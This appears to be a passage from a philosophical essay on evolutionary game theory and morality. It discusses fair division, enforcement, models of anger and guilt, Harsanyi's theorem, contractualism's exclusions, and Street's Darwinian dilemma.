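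As in a single population, rare mistakes favour equal division in the long run. Suppose each group has 100 people, and each person chooses the claim that would have yielded the most in the last round but errs one time in a hundred. Blues stop claiming two thirds if more than a quarter of Greens claim half, because claiming two thirds then yields less than (1 − ¼) × ⅔ = ½ on average, and claiming half yields ½. To overturn equal division, more than a third of one group would have to claim two thirds. So 26 simultaneous mistakes can end the unfair custom, but at least 34 are needed to bring it back, which makes equal division stochastically stable. However, it would take about 3 × 10²⁸ rounds, on average, before 26 Greens made the same mistake at once.

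Binmore could answer that he asks for fairness as well as stability and efficiency, but he also thinks that justice is simply keeping to the prevailing contract. According to Widerquist, this means that whatever a society can usually punish effectively is immoral there. Binmore's example is driving on the right in Sweden, which was immoral until the law changed in 1967. A Green who claims half would also be acting immorally, because she breaks the custom and goes hungry as a result. Widerquist argues that, on Binmore's view, a slave who tries to escape is immoral, even though she never accepted the contract and doesn't benefit from it.

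Binmore holds that people may still campaign for any reform they like, simply because they like it. Widerquist points out that this helps only where it is safe to speak. Where a society punishes reformers, they too count as immoral by Binmore's standard, however brave they are. An escaping slave does break the code her society enforces, but critics object to the claim that this settles whether she does wrong. Binmore makes that claim on the grounds that our beliefs about justice come from our culture. As Widerquist notes, we can accept this and still think some of those beliefs are mistaken.

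### What it costs to keep a norm or change one

Even if stability doesn't make a norm good, we can study it to learn what a good norm would need. Suppose that 26 Greens agree to claim half until the Blues give way. While this lasts, each of them loses a third of a cake per round. If all 100 Greens shared the loss, each would lose about 0.09 of a cake per round, and once the Blues switched to claiming half, every Green would gain a sixth of a cake in every later round. The protest is therefore well worth it for the group. But each Green would get the same benefit by letting others hold out and bear the loss. To overcome that, the Greens need something like a union with a strike fund.

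We can also calculate how large a penalty is needed to sustain a norm that would otherwise collapse. Suppose strangers play the Prisoner's Dilemma only once, with the usual payoffs, so cooperation won't last by itself. A court could sustain it by fining every defector more than 2, the most anyone can gain by defecting. If the court catches only one defector in four, the fine has to be more than 8.

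Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of the court. Two cooperators get 6 between them and two defectors get 2, so if the court costs more than 4 per encounter, people are better off without it. An ideal that always needed such an expensive court would be unworkable, even if nobody objected to it in principle. Enforcement can also have drawbacks other than expense. Hunter-gatherers share food very equally, but Binmore says they do so largely because others would punish them if they didn't, and that many of us would find the constant envious monitoring unbearable.

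People who deal with each other regularly may not need a court. Binmore describes diamond traders in Antwerp who hand each other stones to examine without a written contract, because the market shuts out anyone suspected of cheating. A court for strangers, however, has to employ people with interests of their own. A defector facing a fine of 8 would rather pay an inspector 5 to look away. Binmore points out that police and judges are players in the same game as everyone else. The inspector therefore also needs a reason to refuse the bribe, such as a salary she would lose if caught.

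## Whether models of moral behaviour explain morality

An inspector who refuses a bribe only to keep her salary acts just like one who refuses because taking it would be wrong. A model that records only what people do represents both in the same way. Evolutionary models, which researchers often present as explanations of where morality came from, may explain only conduct that looks moral.

### From a model to a norm

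Arguments from these models mostly follow the same pattern, which Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, sets out in four steps. For fair division they are:

1. People tend to divide a windfall equally when nobody has a special claim to it.
2. People deal with one another again and again.
3. In a model where people deal with one another repeatedly and copy whatever succeeds, nearly everyone ends up claiming half.
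4. So people came to divide things equally by copying whatever succeeded.

Something else could have produced the same habit, so the conclusion is at best probable. Veit borrows the economist Robert Sugden's formulation that if a cause produces an effect in the model, and both occur in the real world, we have some reason to think the cause produces the effect there too. That reason is stronger the more closely the model resembles the circumstances in which the norm arose.

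Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, doubts that the cake game much resembles the situations our ancestors faced. When two of them came across a fruit tree, one was usually strong enough to take what he wanted. A referee with the power to enforce the rules could have taken everything himself. Kitcher thinks alliances mattered more. Suppose three animals have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and the strongest always gets the fruit. The other two have a combined strength of 7, so they can drive him off.

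Each animal then has a reason to be an ally that others want, and a weak one may do best by asking for a small share. If she accepts a fifth of each tree's fruit and others team up with her ten times, she gets two trees' worth, compared with one and a half if she insists on half and they team up with her three times. Selection could therefore favour accepting unequal shares. The cake game leaves this out, because a player's claim doesn't affect who will deal with her later.

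### Conduct without guilt or resentment

Even a model that got the history right might explain something other than morality. Justin D'Arms (2000), in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, says that people who give evolutionary explanations of morality tend to say very little about what morality is. If morality just means making sacrifices to help others, the models may explain it, but bees do that too, and presumably they aren't moral. Human morality plausibly also includes sanctions such as punishment and guilt, and Skyrms's model of the cake game doesn't include guilt.

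A greedy newcomer among fair people gets no cake, and noticing this is enough to give her a reason to change. Volkov quotes D'Arms as saying that on this account "recognition of the lost returns should suffice", so we would have no need for feelings of guilt. Yet people do feel guilty about taking too much, even when they gained by it. O'Connor cites evidence that such emotions matter to how people act. Sociopaths can reason and learn perfectly well, but their emotional deficits keep them from behaving morally in the normal way. If noticing one's losses were enough, they should behave as morally as anyone else.

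Kitcher makes a similar point about resentment. Suppose one rival picks the last ripe plums before you arrive, and another runs off with your half of the plums the two of you gathered. Both leave you with fewer plums, but you resent only the second. A model in which greedy mutants die out doesn't explain why you would see any difference between the two rivals. Kitcher credits Skyrms with showing that conduct that accords with our sense of justice can evolve, but adds that this needn't account for the "superstructure of concepts and principles" that we use to judge such conduct.

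### People who recite their rules

D'Arms's complaint does not rule out a better model that includes what Skyrms's lacks. In *Philosophical reflections*, the last chapter of his 2007 book, Alexander doubts that evolutionary game theory alone could provide one. According to Veit, Alexander distinguishes between conforming to morality "thinly" and "thickly". Someone who gives to the poor only to improve his reputation conforms thinly. To conform thickly, he would also need enough of the right beliefs, intentions and desires.

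An evolutionary model shows only how common each strategy is. We can label a strategy "punish", but the model fits equally well whether people are punishing wrongdoers or merely acting as if they were. It therefore doesn't explain "why people really punish", which is what Alexander wants to know.

Volkov illustrates the objection with a world where nobody has our moral motives. Each morning the people there recite their rules for the day and remind themselves that following them is the most profitable way to live. One rule is to punish anyone who doesn't share evenly, even at a cost to themselves. Another is to stop sharing if the people around them have stopped and are doing better. These people may act just as moral people would, and the evolutionary models fit them as well as they fit us, but they act only out of expedience.

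He also describes the reverse case, in which a dictatorship forces citizens to inform on their neighbours. The citizens feel very guilty and long to stop. Their behaviour doesn't show this, yet it would be odd to say they have no morality. Volkov calls this akrasia, or weakness of will, though fear seems a better explanation. Either way, we can't measure how moral a population is by its conduct alone.

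The objection assumes that motives are an important part of morality. Some philosophers think a person can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at all reluctant to do it. Volkov notes that these philosophers will find the objection less troubling. But they can still accept that most people have moral motives, and an account of how morality evolved should presumably explain those too.

### Volkov's model of anger

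Volkov answers Alexander by defining morality as something a model can include. He first distinguishes the feeling of guilt from the motivation it gives people to apologise. He thinks a program could represent the motivation but not the feeling.

He then adopts what the philosopher Jesse Prinz calls epistemic emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. In the simplest version, to judge that genocide is bad is to have a negative emotion about it. Psychologists such as Haidt define an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines people to do. Unfair treatment, for example, triggers anger, which inclines people to correct the offender at some loss to both sides. If morality consists of emotions, and emotions consist of triggers and tendencies to act, researchers can model morality one emotion at a time.

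Volkov's simulation does this for anger. In it, 200 players play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Each starts with six neighbours, and the program then redirects about a tenth of the links at random. The payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, as in the Tit for Tat example.

Some players are ordinary and others can get angry. An angry player loses some utility whenever a partner defects. If she was cooperating at the time, she may also punish the defector. Punishing him harms them both, but it also gives her satisfaction, and the more satisfaction it gives her, the more likely she is to do it.

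Each round, some players reconsider whether to cooperate and tend to switch to whatever earns more among their neighbours. Angry players start defecting only if the gain is greater than their aversion to defection. A smaller number of players compare the two types among their neighbours and may change type, which Volkov intends to represent natural selection rather than learning. He reports results for two sets of values, with 100 runs of 10,000 rounds each:

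| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to defection | 1 | 0.1 |
| Satisfaction from punishing | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cost of punishing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm to the defector | 2 | 2 |
| Angry cooperator's payoff against a defector if she lets it go | 0 | 0.9 |
| Her payoff if she punishes him | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| A mix that can last | Angry and ordinary cooperators | Angry cooperators and angry defectors |

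In the first mix everyone cooperates, but the population isn't completely moral on the emotionist definition because some members lack anger. In the second, the population is completely moral even though some people defect. Angry defectors never punish anyone, so within a round they act exactly like ordinary defectors. Volkov counts them as moral because of what influences their choices, so they can be moral without acting morally, like the citizens who inform on their neighbours.

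Volkov calls the simulation "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger. Real anger also warns onlookers that you are ready to punish them, and it affects people's choices in much more complicated ways. He sets aside whether the results would hold if the model were changed, and he leaves it to others to find out whether anything like this happened in human prehistory.

He also admits that emotionism gets some cases wrong. You may feel nothing about a wrong you did twenty years ago, and you may feel intense shame at tripping in front of someone you have a crush on, which isn't a moral matter. He thinks his argument can survive this. Alexander's objection covers every plausible conception of morality, so one conception that a model can represent would refute it.

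### Does the model contain real anger?

The people who recite their rules could add new ones, such as "if someone defects while you are cooperating, punish him three times out of four" and "don't start defecting unless it pays at least 1 more than cooperating". They would then act much like Volkov's angry players. Volkov accepts that one can always interpret a model as being only about behaviour, but says that the anger mechanism would then correspond to nothing. This seems wrong, because the mechanism would correspond to the new rules.

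He also argues that as models become more complicated, it will be more natural to see them as representing real anger. But complexity alone isn't a sign of emotion, since income tax software is very complicated and nobody thinks it is angry.

Volkov's better defence is that his angry players respond differently to temptation. The people in his imaginary world stop sharing when their neighbours do better by stopping. Someone with moral convictions doesn't give them up so easily, and in the first setting an angry player keeps cooperating unless defecting would gain her more than 1. The earlier models leave out this difference between moral and expedient people.

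It is still a difference in behaviour. But functionalists think that an emotion is whatever plays a certain role in linking people's circumstances to their actions, so anger consists of enough differences of this kind. On this view, people who followed a full enough set of these rules, and couldn't drop them at will, would really be angry. If functionalists are wrong, Alexander's objection applies to even the most detailed model. Volkov and Alexander therefore seem to disagree about what an emotion is, which no simulation can settle.

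Functionalists should still worry about what triggers the anger. Volkov treats emotions as functions from behaviour to behaviour, but psychologists often describe the triggers in moral terms, such as "unfair treatment" or "one's own wrongdoing". To react to unfairness, you have to distinguish it from other ways of losing out, as you did with the plums. In the simulation, the trigger is a partner's defection. An angry player minds it even if she is defecting too, and she never minds when someone defects on a third person. Her anger therefore looks more like a dislike of losing than resentment of injustice.

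A modeller could add anger on behalf of others, or anger only at unfair acts. But she would then have to specify in advance which acts are unfair, and Kitcher wanted to know how people came to draw that distinction.

Triggers and tendencies may also be too coarse to distinguish one emotion from another. For guilt, Volkov draws on Grant Ramsey and Michael Deem's account, in which wrongdoers send a signal that harms themselves and arouses empathy in others. Kurth (2023), in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, objects that Ramsey and Deem don't adequately distinguish guilt from shame, so we can't tell which of the two they have explained.

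### Anger as a term in a utility function

Most of the anger in the simulation consists of numbers added to or subtracted from payoffs, like the moral terms in the utility functions of Capraro and Perc. Suppose two angry players have the values of the first setting and always punish when they can. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If only one defects, he gets 4 − 2 = 2 and the other gets 1.5. If both defect, each gets 2 − 1 = 1. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so the players are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, just as Tanya and Cinque aren't once they mind breaking their promise enough.

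Someone who thinks that utility functions capture morality could therefore welcome Volkov's reply. The critics said that the models left out moral motives, and he added them mainly by changing the utilities. The one exception is his rule for when a player starts defecting, which depends on what the player is already doing. One could treat that as a loss of utility from switching.

A modeller also has to specify which payoffs determine whether a type spreads. In Alger and Weibull's theory, only material payoffs, such as the number of offspring, matter. In Volkov's simulation, players change type by comparing payoffs, and his description suggests that these include the emotional terms. If they do, an angry cooperator who punishes a defector gets 1.5, while an ordinary cooperator in her position gets 1. Anger has an advantage here only because revenge is satisfying. If we count only material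 payoffs, the angry cooperator gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and would have done better not to punish.

This is a serious problem, because Volkov himself says we need to explain how motives that harm the people who have them persisted. The satisfaction could stand for a real benefit, such as deterring others from defecting against the punisher later. But we would need another model to show that the benefit is large enough, and that it goes to those who punish rather than to neighbours who leave the punishing to them.

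### Explaining part of morality

In *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, O'Connor (2016) studies how emotions evolved without building them into every model. She points out that emotions can benefit people by causing adaptive behaviour. She therefore starts with an emotion that psychologists have already studied, identifies the behaviour it causes, and models how that behaviour could evolve. She then returns to the psychological evidence to improve the model.

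Guilt, for example, makes people apologise, make amends and even punish themselves. These behaviours all disadvantage the person who feels guilty, so it is puzzling that they evolved. O'Connor considers people who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, usually cooperate, and respond to defection with defection. If one of them defects by accident, the two can keep retaliating against each other. An apology could end the retaliation, but cheats can apologise too and then defect again.

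Requiring a sacrifice with each apology can deter insincere ones. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and two players are stuck defecting on each other and getting 1 a round. If an apology restores cooperation for ten rounds, a sincere player gains (3 − 1) × 10 = 20. A cheat who apologises and defects at once gains 5 − 1 = 4 before her partner stops trusting her. So if apologising means giving up more than 4 points but less than 20, only a sincere player benefits from it.

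Large sacrifices also make guilt less likely to evolve, since the people who feel it have to make them. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, consider both guilt that makes an apology more trustworthy and guilt that makes it require a sacrifice. If expressions of guilt are even slightly reliable, the sacrifice can be smaller. In the example, if people see through half of all false apologies, a cheat can expect to gain only 2, so any sacrifice greater than 2 will deter her.

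The evidence also counts against some explanations, such as the idea that guilt evolved purely to signal that someone is trustworthy. We would expect such a signal to be easy to see, but guilt, unlike anger and fear, has no typical facial expression or posture.

O'Connor's model also fits the people who recite their rules, since they could adopt a rule of costly apology. She accepts that a model of altruistic behaviour can't identify which psychological trait produces it, since any trait that causes the behaviour would fit the model. But we already know from psychology that people feel guilt, and the model suggests what guilt might be good for.

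Alexander reaches a similar view. According to Veit, he thinks that evolutionary game theory can explain some of our moral theories if we combine it with psychology and the study of how people decide with limited time and information. People can't work out the long-run consequences of everything they might do, so they have a reason to hold moral convictions and follow moral rules instead of calculating what would benefit them each time. For example, if your neighbour's dog barks all night, you probably don't even consider poisoning it.

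O'Connor calls her account of guilt partial. It leaves out culture, which strongly affects what people feel guilty about. She thinks guilt probably evolved through genes and culture influencing each other.

Veit defends the more modest claim that these models provide what philosophers call how-possibly explanations, which show how something could have come about without showing that it did. Such an explanation is enough to refute the claim that natural selection can only produce selfish creatures. Veit also thinks that many such models together can make an explanation more credible. Alexander's book has twenty, covering cooperation, trust, fairness and retribution in five kinds of population, from those whose members meet at random to networks in which people choose their partners.

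Levy objects that we mostly learn about the models themselves from this kind of work. Veit replies that Alexander makes his populations more realistic step by step, and that other sciences can test the results. His example comes from Alex Rosenberg and Stefan Linquist, who consider whether humans first learned to cooperate by hunting big game, as in the stag hunt. The evidence suggests that gathering food was more worthwhile than hunting big game, so the hunt would not have had the payoffs the model requires. They propose instead that people cooperated in looking after children, which also has the structure of a stag hunt. Since the same model fits both explanations, we could not have used it to choose between them.

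To compare many models, we also need some idea of what they represent. Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, thinks that modellers can answer the charge that their games are arbitrary and oversimplified, but only if they consider what fairness and justice are. For example, before we can say that several models agree about fairness, we have to know whether claiming half of a cake and refusing an insulting offer are instances of the same norm.

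Veit is right that we shouldn't reject an explanation of morality because it is incomplete, but an explanation of fair conduct doesn't necessarily explain any part of guilt or resentment. Darwin, whom Veit quotes, imagined that if people were raised in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. He thought such people would have a conscience, as we do, but would feel obliged to do different things. The cake models may help to explain why our consciences favour equal shares, but they assume that we have consciences. O'Connor's work on guilt begins to explain why we do.

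## What the formal models leave unsaid about moral value

We could completely explain how people came to have consciences and still not know whether those consciences can be trusted. We could also explain the consciences of the women in Darwin's example, who think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. To say that these women are mistaken, we have to make a claim about what is good or right. The numbers in a formal model can look like such claims, because we tend to read a higher number as a better result for whoever receives it.

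### From utilities to well-being

Harsanyi's theorem is the most ambitious attempt to get from such numbers to moral value. It concludes that overall good is a weighted sum of people's utilities, whereas utilitarians hold that it is the sum of their well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that these may be different sums:

1. The utilities in the theorem come from rankings of gambles.
2. They agree with well-being about which outcomes are better for a person, but they may not agree about how much better.
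3. Which outcome has the greatest total well-being depends on how much better each is for each person.
4. So the theorem doesn't show that overall good is the sum of well-being.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, separates two problems here. One is how to compare different people. Suppose a town can afford a swimming pool, which Ann prefers, or a library, which Ben prefers:

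| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Ben's utilities tripled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Library | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pool has the greater sum with the original numbers, and the library does when Ben's numbers are tripled. Yet Ben would make the same choices in both cases, because tripling all his utilities triples the expected utility of every gamble and leaves their order unchanged. For example, he is still indifferent between the pool and an even chance of the library or nothing, since 1 is half of 2 and 3 is half of 6. We therefore can't tell which column is right by watching what Ben chooses.

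We could fix the units by giving everyone 1 for their best outcome and 0 for their worst. The pool would then get 1 + ½ and the library ⅓ + 1, so we would choose the pool. But this assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to everyone, even if Ben needs the library to finish school and Ann would merely enjoy a swim. Harsanyi suggested asking whether we would rather be Ann, with her tastes, or Ben, with his, under each plan. That is probably close to how we compare people in everyday life, but two careful judges can give different answers. Greaves accepts this part of the criticism, since the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

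The other problem arises even for one person, because utility need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and everyone's utility were the square root of their well-being. If three outcomes give Ann well-being of 0, 25 and 100, her utilities are 0, 5 and 10. The middle outcome then ranks equally with an even chance of the worst and the best, although it gives her only a quarter of the well-being of the best.

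Now suppose one policy gives Ann 100 and Ben 0, and another gives them 36 each. Total well-being is 100 under the first and 72 under the second, so a utilitarian chooses the first. The utilities add up to 10 and 12, so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights ranks the second higher. A theory that gives extra weight to the worse off in this way is prioritarianism, one of utilitarianism's main rivals.

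Harsanyi thought the objection pointless. He replied that if we ought to maximise a sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves offers a better defence. She thinks "well-being" was unclear before decision theory, much as calling one box "twice as big" as another is unclear until we know whether it refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. People could say which of two lives was better, but their use of the word didn't determine how many times better it was. On this view, Harsanyi could give the word a precise meaning, as physicists did with "mass" after Einstein.

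To resist this defence, Sen and Weymark need a scale of well-being that doesn't come from gambles. Greaves considers a few. If well-being is happiness, we might count the smallest possible steps between two degrees of happiness, or neuroscientists might find that happiness depends on how fast certain neurons fire. Both proposals depend on facts that nobody has established. Sen imagined a defender saying that the numbers reflect introspection, but it is hard to believe that anyone could tell 36 from 40 by introspection.

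The wide acceptance of Sen's critique isn't strong evidence for it. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse the critique without examining it further. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out, though he doesn't think it saves Harsanyi's argument.

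Greaves seems right that much of this dispute is about words. Anyone who accepts the theorem's premises and equal weights should give Ann and Ben 36 each in the example, whether or not they call this utilitarian. But then Harsanyi has chosen a meaning for "well-being" rather than measured something utilitarians had already identified, and they can ask why this quantity is the one that matters.

This kind of defence isn't available when payoffs measure fitness, because "well-being" doesn't mean anything like number of offspring. A breed of caged hen may have far more descendants than any wild bird even though all the hens live badly.

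### Those who can't help or harm us

Many models of how moral rules arise would also give the hens no protection. In models of mutual advantage, such as David Gauthier's, moral rules are terms that self-interested people would accept because each does better with them than without them. An agreement with someone benefits you only if they could otherwise harm you or withhold help, so these models seem to imply that you owe nothing to anyone who can do neither.

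In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, patient players cooperate because a defector loses the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose Tanya instead shares an orchard with a creature too weak to affect her. Each day she gets a payoff of 5 if she takes all the fruit and 3 if she leaves some. If δ is the chance of another day, she can expect 5/(1 − δ) from always taking everything and 3/(1 − δ) from always sharing. Taking everything gives her more however patient she is, because the creature can't make her later days worse.

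Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought that we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but that justice wouldn't restrain us and they could have no property. *Hume on Resentment* notes that he describes their position in social terms, such as command and obedience, yet denies that our dealings with them would be a society, since a society "supposes a degree of equality". Hume added that Europeans had been tempted to see their own relation to American Indians this way, and had abandoned both justice and humanity in how they treated them.

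In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier accepted that his own theory, which ties morality to mutual benefit, excludes animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities. This is defensible as a claim about how much of morality self-interest can support. People may also have duties to the weak that come from sympathy, as Hume thought, and Gauthier's argument doesn't cover those duties.

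Martha Nussbaum objects in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that contract theories based on mutual advantage make the most basic claims of justice depend on bargaining power. She thinks they conflate who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. A child with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to help draft a constitution, but it doesn't follow that the constitution should protect her only as a favour to her parents. Nussbaum would start from the dignity of each creature and what it needs to live well. She also thinks people cooperate for reasons other than advantage, including compassion and a love of justice.

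Defenders of contract theories have tried to include more beings. Eggers points out that the agreement is hypothetical, so it is a mistake to exclude someone merely because they can't consent. We can ask what a baby or a comatose patient would agree to. But this doesn't help the creature in the orchard, because Tanya would gain nothing from an agreement with it, whether hypothetical or real.

We could also include affection in the payoffs. If the creature's hunger lowers Tanya's payoff by more than 2, she will leave it some fruit. The creature is safe for as long as she cares, but one that nobody cares about gets nothing. Insurance protects some people more reliably. Anyone may become disabled later in life, so self-interested people have a reason to agree to support those who do. This gives them no self-interested reason to support people who are disabled from birth.

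Gauthier relied on the overlap between generations to bring future people into his theory. We deal with our children, who will deal with theirs, so a chain of agreements could connect us to people we will never meet. This works best when the harm from a bad agreement appears quickly. If a cheap way of storing waste is safe for 200 years and then leaks, every generation before the leak may do better by leaving the waste where it is.

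The most promising approach is to have people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Suppose some fruit is worth 4 to the creature, which is hungrier than Tanya. If Tanya takes everything, she gets 5 and the creature gets 0. If she shares, she gets 3 and the creature gets 4. Someone with an even chance of being either of them expects 2.5 from a rule that lets Tanya take everything and 3.5 from a rule that makes her share, so they choose sharing. But this depends on deciding to include the creature among those they might turn out to be. If they know they will be Tanya, they choose the rule that lets her take everything.

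*Contractualism on animals* argues that people who choose rules out of self-interest, and know that they are rational agents, will give basic rights only to rational agents. It makes a similar argument about T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, in which people look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. They won't agree to give animals rights unless they may rely on prior beliefs about animals' moral standing, and in that case the agreement doesn't explain why animals have that standing.

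Nussbaum's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that mutual advantage explains all of justice. It doesn't show that utility functions have to leave anyone out. Bentham's function includes the pleasure and pain of animals, and a function can represent a rule against cruelty by assigning 0 to cruel acts, whoever the victim is. But Bentham had to decide that animals count before he could add up their pains. Harsanyi's theorem likewise assumes a fixed list of individuals, so it doesn't cover choices that affect who will exist.

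The reputation models have a similar problem. Under all the leading eight rules, a person who fails to help someone in good standing loses their own good standing. Observers in these models can't distinguish someone who was unable to help from someone who refused. A person who can never help anyone will therefore often be in bad standing, and others may then refuse to help them.

### Is and ought

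Suppose a model included everyone and represented their well-being accurately. Tanya might learn from it that breaking her promise would do more harm than good, but she could still ask why that should stop her.

In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how the second follows from the first. For example, someone might argue that societies last longer when people keep their promises, so you ought to keep yours. The conclusion doesn't follow without a premise such as "you ought to do whatever makes your society last". A model of social stability can't supply that premise, and the premise looks false when a society lasts by keeping one group poor.

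Hume's point has trivial exceptions. In standard deontic logic, one can prove without any premises that Jones ought either to visit his neighbours or not to visit them, but this gives him no guidance.

Hume also argued that reason alone is "perfectly inert". We use it to discover what is true, but it can't move us to act unless we already care about something. A proof that confessing breaks a promise will therefore affect what Tanya does only if she cares about promises. Capraro and Perc's utility function includes a number for how much she cares about doing what she thinks is right. Researchers can estimate that number from her behaviour, but nothing in the function determines how large it ought to be.

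G. E. Moore made a related argument about definitions in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose someone says that "good" means "evolutionarily stable". We can agree that claiming half the cake is evolutionarily stable and still wonder whether it is good. If the two expressions meant the same, this would be like knowing a man is unmarried and wondering whether he is a bachelor. Moore thought such a question stays open whatever natural property we put in the definition, and he concluded that goodness isn't a natural property.

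That conclusion goes too far. People could once wonder whether water was H₂O, although it was H₂O all along. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) describes philosophers who think that goodness could likewise be identical with some natural property, even though the words differ in meaning. Moore's argument succeeds against anyone who defines "good" as whatever a model favours, but someone who claims that goodness is identical with what the model favours needs evidence, as chemists did for water.

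### Street's argument from evolution

Street's own argument concerns moral realism, which, as she defines it, is the view that some things are good or right independently of what anyone values, or would value after reflection. She thinks natural selection has had an enormous influence on our values. For instance, we judge that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that they should kill another male's offspring, and our considered moral judgements would probably be different too. Realists have to say how this influence relates to the moral truth, and Street argues that both possible answers are bad.

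Moral realists can say that natural selection's influence on our values is unrelated to the moral truth. Letting selection shape our values would then be like sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by luck, so most of our moral beliefs would probably be false. An obvious reply is that we can correct our values by reasoning about them. Street answers that we can assess a value only by relying on other values, which selection has also influenced.

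Realists can instead say that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. The judgement that you should help those who have helped you prompts a useful response to a situation, much as a reflex pulls your hand away from a hot stove. It helped our ancestors to have children because of what it made them do, and we can explain this without supposing that the judgement was true.

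The cake models illustrate Street's point. The replicator equation contains only payoffs and the frequency of each strategy. If it explains why people came to claim half, it does so without assuming that equal shares are fair. But Street needs an explanation of moral judgements, and these models mostly explain conduct. She also admits that her account of human evolution is speculative. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* tentatively suggests that no plausible evolutionary hypothesis gives arguments like hers the support they need.

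Realists have replied to each step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that our capacity to make moral judgements might have evolved even if we worked out many of the judgements for ourselves, as we did in physics. We may believe that all people have equal dignity because we have grasped that they do. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the hypothesis that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths against the three main objections to it.

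Others accept that selection did not track moral truth, but deny that our moral judgements could be true only by luck. David Enoch suggests that survival is generally good, so selection for judgements that help us survive also pushes us towards many true ones. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma raises no new problem for realists, because they can accept one side if a certain normative claim is true and the other if it is false.

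The difficulty with Enoch's reply is that he assumes survival is good, which is the kind of belief selection would have given us whether or not it was true. He can answer that we can't check any of our basic beliefs without relying on some of them. For instance, we use our eyes to test whether eyes are reliable. According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katia Vavova argues that Street's argument works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses a related reply, that Street's argument would apply equally to our reasons for belief. If it showed that what we ought to do depends on our attitudes, it would also show that what we ought to believe does, which seems absurd.

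These replies make it doubtful that evolution refutes moral realism. They don't show that evolution supports it, since Enoch's reply assumes that survival is good, which biology doesn't establish. Street thinks that values depend on our attitudes, not that nothing is good or bad. If she is right, we should expect selection to have influenced both our attitudes and our values.

### Naturalists who locate morality in cooperation

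Some naturalists think morality doesn't have the kind of authority these arguments require. Binmore, a relativist, thinks justice is simply keeping to the prevailing social contract. If he is right, there is nothing more to derive, which answers Hume, but the Greens can then appeal only to their own preferences.

Philip Kitcher's account gives critics of a custom more grounds for objecting to it. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes ethics as something people invented to solve a problem. Our ancestors lived in small groups and cared about one another, but not reliably. Suppose you and a friend gather plums and you eat them all while she goes hungry. Kitcher calls this an altruism failure. Such failures caused constant tension, and rules such as "share what you gather" reduced it. For Kitcher, ethics makes progress when new rules reduce this tension more effectively, and a moral claim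 is true if people would keep accepting it however long that progress continued. A Green could then argue that the custom is an altruism failure because Blues don't respond to what Greens need.

One can still ask whether a rule that remedies altruism failures is right. A group might reduce tension by driving out anyone who complains. Kitcher would say that this doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores the wishes of those driven out. But that answer works only if everyone's wishes count, including those of people the group can easily do without. Kitcher also recognises that ethics has acquired other functions over time and that they can conflict, and knowing its original function doesn't tell us which should now come first.

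Sterelny and Fraser (2017) defend a form of moral realism in *Evolution and Moral Realism*. They think moral facts are facts about which practices support cooperation, and moral truths are rules that belong to the best sets of norms for sustaining it. These facts don't depend on anyone's opinion, so a group can be wrong about which norms would help it cooperate, just as it can be wrong about which plants are poisonous.

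This gives Sterelny and Fraser an answer to Street. If moral truths are truths about cooperation, people who recognised them would have done better, so it makes sense that selection favoured recognising them. They describe several ways this could happen. People notice how others react to being helped or hurt, they see how neighbours with different norms fare, and groups with better norms tend to do well. Sterelny and Fraser think, for instance, that Europeans gave up cruelty as public entertainment partly because it is true that one shouldn't be cruel.

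Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of moral beliefs. They compare them to ancient astronomy, which people used successfully to navigate and track the seasons despite being badly mistaken about what the stars were. Moral beliefs also mark who belongs to a group and serve the interests of elites, and we shouldn't expect beliefs that spread for those reasons to be accurate.

Sterelny and Fraser suppose that if people could cooperate only with wide support for cruel punishments, we would respond to cruelty differently. On their view the moral truth might be different too, but it is hard to accept that cruelty would then be right rather than a terrible necessity. They say that the profits of cooperation must be "appropriately distributed, and hence stable", but the Blues' custom is stable and wastes nothing. To condemn it, they would have to show that a fairer custom supports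 cooperation better, or accept fairness as a separate value. Their account also seems to leave out the creature in the orchard, since Tanya can cooperate with other people while taking all its fruit.

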